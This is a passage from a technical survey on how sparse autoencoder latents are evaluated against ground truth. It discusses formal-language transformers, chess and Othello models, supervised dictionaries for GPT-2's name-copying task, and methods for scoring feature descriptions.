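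The model normally produces the difference between A and B with its third number, which the edit didn't touch. The edit moved a signal from the first number, which the output ignores, into the second, which is normally zero. So the result doesn't show that this direction carries the difference between A and B.

An autoencoder wouldn't necessarily help here. If it were trained on the activations for A and B, one latent along (2, 0, 1) would reconstruct them perfectly. That latent is statistically sound because the two numbers it combines always change together, but the model uses only one of them. To find out which one, we have to look at the computation.

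Whether a feature is useful is also a separate question, because it depends on the task. The survey describes a system that removes information about language from text embeddings, so that a search can find matching documents in any language. Other researchers strengthen the same kind of information to make a model answer in a chosen language. In one test of this task, directions computed from differences in average activations scored 84.5, and directions built from autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Even a correct list of features wouldn't show which ones are useful or whether an autoencoder is the best way to use them.

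### What a recovery score entitles one to say

A Matryoshka autoencoder had an MCC of 0.79 on SynthSAEBench-16k, and its latents pointed to about 4,091 different features. Its scores show that, on sparse sums of fixed directions with these firing rates and trees, an autoencoder of this width and training recipe learned directions fairly close to the planted ones and detected them fairly accurately. They don't show that it learned 4,091 concepts or that 79% of its latents on a language model would be meaningful, because the planted features had no meaning and MCC isn't a percentage of latents.

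Loose wording makes it easy to confuse claims about decomposition with claims about meaning. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about model internals from 50 papers. For roughly half of them, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results. The word "feature" is an obvious source of confusion, because it means a direction that someone planted in synthetic work but often means a concept in work on language models.

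A low score can indicate that people will misinterpret an autoencoder's latents, even though the score doesn't measure meaning. If an autoencoder mixes a parent feature with its children in synthetic data, it will probably do the same to any features with similar statistics, whatever those features represent. A person who gives the mixed latent a simple name will usually get it wrong. There are exceptions, such as a latent that merges capital and lower-case L, where the mixture is the concept the person wanted.

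## What happens when the known features have a meaning?

The planted features in SynthSAEBench-16k have no meaning. Researchers can instead plant known information, such as a grammatical rule or the position of a chess piece, in the input of a trained network and let the network compute the activation vectors. They can then check whether a description of a latent is correct. Because the network uses the information to produce an output, they can also check what a latent contributes to that output.

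The drawback is that nobody knows the correct directions any more. A researcher may know that a sentence contains an adjective, but the network could use one direction for adjectives, several, or none. Without planted directions to compare the latents with, researchers can't calculate MCC. And if no latent detects adjectives, they can't tell whether the autoencoder missed a feature or the network never had one.

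### Formal languages

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three artificial languages with explicit rules:

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types, such as ( [ ] ).
- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, such as "plus 3 times 2 5". After "plus 3 times", two more expressions have to follow.
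- English is a small fragment of English grammar with simple subject-verb-object sentences.

The transformers had two blocks and 128-dimensional activation vectors, and more than 99% of the strings they produced were valid. Menon and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first block.

TopK autoencoders learned latents that matched the rules well. One latent fired only when the number of open brackets was above a threshold. In Expr, another fired exactly when a single expression was still missing. In English, TopK autoencoders learned latents for every part of speech. L1 autoencoders consistently failed to learn interpretable latents.

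The results depended heavily on training details. When reconstructions from TopK autoencoders replaced the real activations, the English transformer produced valid sentences 92% of the time without normalization, but only 0.4% of the time when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalized. These figures are averages over all widths and sparsity settings, some of which were probably unsuitable, so they show how sensitive the method was to training details rather than how well it can work.

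In the more important experiment, Menon and colleagues changed a latent and observed what the transformer did. If the transformer uses the Expr latent as a signal that one expression is missing, forcing that latent to its highest value should make the transformer stop after one more expression. But a sequence that needed eight more expressions still got eight, whether the researchers set the latent to its highest value, to zero, or to the negative of its highest value. Forcing the adjective latent up or down also left the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives in the output practically unchanged.

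They conclude that the Expr latent is only correlated with the counter, which may go slightly too far. The experiment shows that changing this latent alone doesn't matter, but other latents could also carry the same information, or the second block could recompute it from the earlier tokens. Still, anyone who had judged these latents by how well they detect grammatical properties would have expected the interventions to work.

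### Training for causal effects

Menon and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Take two tokens from the same sequence, and let l₁ and l₂ be the lists of latent outputs on them. Let g be everything that comes after the encoder: the decoder, the second block and the final scores for the next token. The new term is the average squared difference between

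g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the score for "a noun comes next" is 4 with l₁ and 0 with l₂. With latents halfway between the two, the score should be 2. If it is still 4, the squared difference is 4, and training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce it. Each token's partner is the one with the most similar latents, so that small changes in the latents have proportionate effects too.

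With this term, the English autoencoders learned latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected. For example, only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, and raising the adjective latent made nouns more common. But once the mix of words had shifted noticeably, the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply.

The term rewards proportional effects rather than causal effects as such. A latent that never influences the output satisfies it perfectly, because neither expression depends on that latent. Menon and colleagues argue that the term also favors features used by the MLP, whose computation is closer to linear, over features used by attention. Adjectives, verbs and adverbs always allow the same kinds of next word, so the transformer doesn't need attention to predict what follows. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the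 object, and the method found no latent for nouns. It also found nothing in Dyck-2 or Expr, where the transformer needs attention to keep count, so the remedy doesn't help with the counter that had exposed the problem.

### Chess and Othello

Board games provide a richer ground truth, the position on the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two transformers with eight layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors. One was trained on 16 million human chess games, and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Both received only lists of moves, so they have to keep track of the position to predict legal moves, and simple probes can read it from their activations.

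The answer key consists of yes-or-no properties of the board. For chess there are 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so there are 768 properties of the type "a white knight is on f3". Othello has 128. The researchers also listed some strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, and averages over the properties.
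- Board reconstruction first finds all latents that detect a property with a precision of at least 0.95. It predicts that the property holds if any of them fires, and compares the predicted board with the real one on new games.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose three latents each fire on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so the best F1 is only 0.5, but together they identify the knight every time. The best results suggest that something like this was common:

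| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random-weight model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Supervised linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes recover nearly all of the board from the activations, so missing information can't explain an autoencoder's lower score. The choice of properties could still explain it, if the model's features are combinations of pieces rather than single pieces.

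Coverage is less informative for Othello than it looks. Over a full game, the board has about 34 discs on average, so a typical property holds in roughly a quarter of positions. A latent that fired on every position would have a coverage of around 0.4, not far below the 0.52 that the best autoencoder reached. Board reconstruction doesn't have this problem because it ignores latents with low precision.

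The low scores on random-weight models are encouraging, given that automated descriptions often scored about as well on random language models as on trained ones. A random network doesn't compute where the pieces are. Tests based on features that a model must compute are therefore less likely to produce high scores for patterns already present in the input.

The scores also showed differences that the usual measures missed. Autoencoders with 8,192 latents looked no better than those with 4,096 on L0 and on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructions, but they scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction. The researchers used the scores to test a new training method, p-annealing, which penalizes the sum of the latents' outputs, each raised to the power p, and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. An output of 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as an output of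 1 when p = 1, but 1.3 times as much when p = 0.2, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents. P-annealing raised coverage above that of ordinary L1 autoencoders.

The scores depend heavily on how the ground-truth properties are defined. The interpretable latents usually tracked properties relative to the player whose turn it was, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only positions where White was about to move. Otherwise, a latent for "my knight on f3" would have looked like a poor detector of a white knight on f3, even though the model's own feature was clear. They acknowledge that the list of properties reflects what researchers thought of. They didn't change any latents to see whether the model's moves changed, so their scores measure only detection.

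### Supervised dictionaries

A well-understood task can supply a reference decomposition as well as labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built one for the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had established roughly how the model does this: it detects which name is repeated and where, then copies the other.

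The researchers described every sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two came first. For each value of each attribute, they calculated a direction:

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

An activation vector should then be close to the overall average plus three of these directions. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted u(Mary) and added u(Anna). They compared the model's output after this edit with its output when they inserted activations from a sentence that had Anna in that place. The outputs matched more than 80% of the time. This is better evidence than a list of labels because it shows that the model can run on this decomposition and respond correctly to changes in it.

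They then compared autoencoders with the supervised dictionary in three ways:

1. Approximation: does the model still do the task when reconstructions replace its activations, and does it fail when they are removed?
2. Control: how many latents have to change to turn one name into another? The program can choose different latents for every sentence, and nobody has to know what they mean.
3. Interpretability: does a latent fire on a simple combination of attribute values, such as a particular name in first position, and do edits based on these labels work?

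In the 2024 preprint, the autoencoders did poorly on control. Those trained on the task's own sentences could be used to change which name came first and, to a small extent, the answer, but this took more changes than with the supervised dictionary. Those trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents for a clear effect, and did about as well as task-trained autoencoders whose decoder directions stayed random.

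The preprint's negative result seems to have been mostly due to tuning and architecture, and it is now out of date, at least for this task. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, a follow-up post, reports that a more thorough search found task-trained autoencoders almost as good as the supervised dictionary for editing. Sparsity predicted editing performance better than the model's performance on the reconstructions did. In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and TopK autoencoders are competitive with supervised features for controlling the model.

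In the preprint, the researchers also found that in one part of the model, the autoencoders learned many latents for answers and few for repeated names, even though both affected the output. The directions for the answers were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders learned more latents for the repeated names. This fits the earlier calculation for rare features, where leaving out a feature adds an error proportional to its squared strength. If two features are equally common and one is 10% stronger, leaving out the stronger one adds 21% more error.

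The autoencoders also split the order of the names into ten or more latents with no clear meaning, although the order has only two possible values. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with two clouds of random points. An autoencoder with many suitably chosen random latents had a lower loss than one with a single ideal latent per cloud, even with unlimited data.

The main weakness of a supervised dictionary is that other attributes might work equally well. For example, we could describe each sentence by its first name, its second name and which of them is repeated. This description contains the same information as the original attributes, but an autoencoder latent for "Mary comes first" would match only the new description. Makelov and colleagues recognize that an autoencoder could therefore score badly for learning different but equally good attributes. Their control test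 reduces this risk because it doesn't require latents to match the chosen attributes.

### Larger models and known circuits

Building such a dictionary by hand requires detailed knowledge of how a model does the task. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automate the search for where task-relevant activations occur in a model and compute reference features there, which makes the approach practical for large models. They call these ground-truth features, but the term is weaker here than in synthetic data, because the features are correct relative to a chosen task and nobody planted their directions.

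Another option is to build the computation into the network. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to carry out known circuits, so researchers know which components perform which steps. The benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, and one of them, ACDC, did substantially better than two versions of an older method, Subnetwork Probing. The benchmark doesn't directly score sparse autoencoders, because a circuit isn't a list of feature directions, but it has the most reliable ground truth of any design here for what a network does with its input. Each transformer performs only one simple algorithm, so success on it is weak evidence about a language model that performs thousands.

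### Latents for single words

Some latents in real language models have meanings so simple that they need no answer key. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used public autoencoders for six models to study latents that respond to one word and its variants. To test a latent's causal role, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector wherever it fired and measured how much the model's score for that word fell.

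Removing the chosen latents lowered the word's score significantly more than removing comparable control latents in 178 of the 208 layers tested. In the formal languages, by contrast, changing a latent had no effect. The researchers had picked latents whose decoder directions resembled the model's own vector for the word, so removing them could lower the word's score almost by arithmetic alone. To check this, they compared the latents with others that were equally similar to a word vector, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

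The effect for ordinary nouns was significant but small. The score fell by 0.063 on average, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6%. Only 13% of latents for these nouns changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of latents for numbers.

The effect also depended on the autoencoder. For 96–98% of latents in the LlamaScope autoencoders, removing the latent barely changed the word's rank in the model's predictions at that layer. That was true of only 62–71% of latents in Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders for the Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the autoencoders were trained, but most of the comparison is between autoencoders for Llama models and ones for Gemma models, so the models themselves may explain part of it. Either way, two latents can detect the same word equally well and still differ in how much the model's output depends on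 them.

### Does a scoring method recognize the right description?

None of these tests covers the step in which a language model or a person describes a latent. The usual scores for descriptions are uncertain, because nobody knows the correct description of a real latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the scores on artificial features with known correct descriptions.

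They created 80 features that respond to text at three levels: strongly, moderately or not at all. One might fire strongly on "furious", moderately on "annoyed", and not at all on "calm". Each feature had a correct description and a reversed one, in which the moderate case was listed as the strong one. A good scoring method should score the correct description higher.

Their own method, DAME, gives a language model the description and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and asks it to rank the passages by activation. It preferred the correct description to the reversed one for all 80 features. A method that predicts the activation on a numerical scale did so for 67, and methods that only predict whether a feature fires did so for at most 22. Counting ties as half, two of these last methods score about 31% and 24%, so they preferred the reversed description more often than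 the correct one.

The test heavily favors DAME, because both descriptions are equally accurate about when the feature fires, and a method that measures only firing has no good basis for choosing between them. The error in the reversed description might not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a "deception" latent fires. The test is still useful because it shows that a description can score highly under some methods and be wrong about something the feature does.

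Zhang and Wang then applied DAME to more than 600 autoencoders on real models. The quarter of latents that contribute most to the total activation were slightly harder to describe than the rest, with 61.8% of orderings correct compared with 64.1%. (Guessing would get 17%.) They checked this without a language model by training 210 autoencoders on synthetic data with known variables. They scored each latent from 0, if it fires independently of every variable, to 1, if it fires only when one particular variable is active. Both groups scored low, but the most active quarter again scored lower, averaging 0.08 to 0.09 compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the rest.

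The result was reversed when latents were scored by their correlation with the best-matching variable, which was 0.45 for the most active latents and 0.27 for the others. Zhang and Wang prefer the first score because correlation penalizes a latent that detects only part of a concept, even if the latent never fires outside that concept. Their preference is reasonable for testing whether a latent has a single meaning, but the first score would be wrong for someone who needs to catch every instance of a concept.

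### Properties planted in cover letters

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026), a study of cover letters, shows how to score detection and description separately. It tests methods in which language models read texts and propose features in words. It does not test sparse autoencoders.

They had a language model write 200 applications for a security engineering job at Google, with 18 planted properties such as years of experience, knowledge of Python and school prestige. Sixteen of these were targets for recovery. The researchers scored each method in two steps:

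- Statistical recovery: do the letters' scores on some discovered feature correlate strongly enough with the planted property?
- Semantic recovery: does that feature also have a name close enough in meaning to the property's name?

A feature that follows years of experience but is called "confident tone" would pass only the first step. The paper's own method, which asks a language model to compare letters two at a time and combines the answers with a statistical model, recovered all 16 properties both statistically and semantically. A stronger language model that read all the letters at once recovered 13 in both senses. When several language models each read a random part of the letters, they recovered 12 statistically but only 11 semantically, so one feature followed a property but had the wrong name.

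The small gap between the two scores here isn't surprising, because these methods start from words and a feature has a name before it has any scores. An autoencoder starts from vectors and its features are described later, so its gap could be much larger. The planted properties were also nearly independent. Arnaudo and colleagues judged the names with an embedding model, which can rate two related but different names as similar.

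### Testing detection, causal role and description together

The designs cover different parts of the problem:

| Design | Detection | Causal role | Correct description | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues, formal languages | Yes | Yes | Only informally | How the transformer represents the rules |
| Karvonen and colleagues, board games | Yes | No | No, the properties come from a fixed list | Whether the model uses the same properties |
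| Makelov and colleagues, supervised dictionaries | Yes | Yes | Partly, from a fixed list | Whether other attributes fit equally well |
| *InterpBench*, known circuits | No | Yes | No | Whether results hold for larger models |
| Cho and colleagues, single words | Yes | Yes | Only for words | Whether abstract latents behave the same way |
| Zhang and Wang, 80 artificial features | No | No | Yes | Whether real latents follow such simple rules |
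| Arnaudo and colleagues, cover letters | Yes, without autoencoders | No | Yes | How a network would represent the properties |

Supervised dictionaries come closest to covering all three, but their labels come from a list the researchers wrote, so nobody has to work out how to describe an unfamiliar latent.

A complete test could start from text with planted properties, as in the cover letters. Some of these properties should often occur together in the training text, because autoencoders tend to mix correlated features. The test set should then separate them, for instance by mentioning fingers without fish to check whether a latent for fish still activates. It should also include properties that must be computed from the text, such as the position in chess.

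The next step would be to confirm that the network uses each property, because an autoencoder shouldn't lose points for missing a property the network ignores. Researchers could change the property in the text and check that the output changes, then build a supervised dictionary and check that editing its directions has the same effect. Training the network to follow a known circuit would make the result more certain, but so far that has worked only for very small networks.

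Each latent would then need three scores, for detection, causal role and description. The detection score would be the F1 on new text. To score causal role, researchers would edit the latent, compare the output with the output for a text in which the property really differs, and check that nothing else changed. To score description, someone who hasn't seen the answer key would describe the latent, and the description would have to do better than near misses such as the reversed ones.

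It would be important to count how many properties have a latent that passes all three tests, because the separate averages don't determine that number. If 80% pass each test, the share that pass all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The experiment with the Expr latent shows that a latent can pass one test easily and fail another completely.

Even in such a test, a latent that matches none of the planted properties is not necessarily wrong, because a trained network may develop features that nobody planted. The chess model did this when it tracked "my" pieces instead of White's. With purely synthetic vectors, the list of features is complete, so researchers can count a latent that matches none of them as an error.
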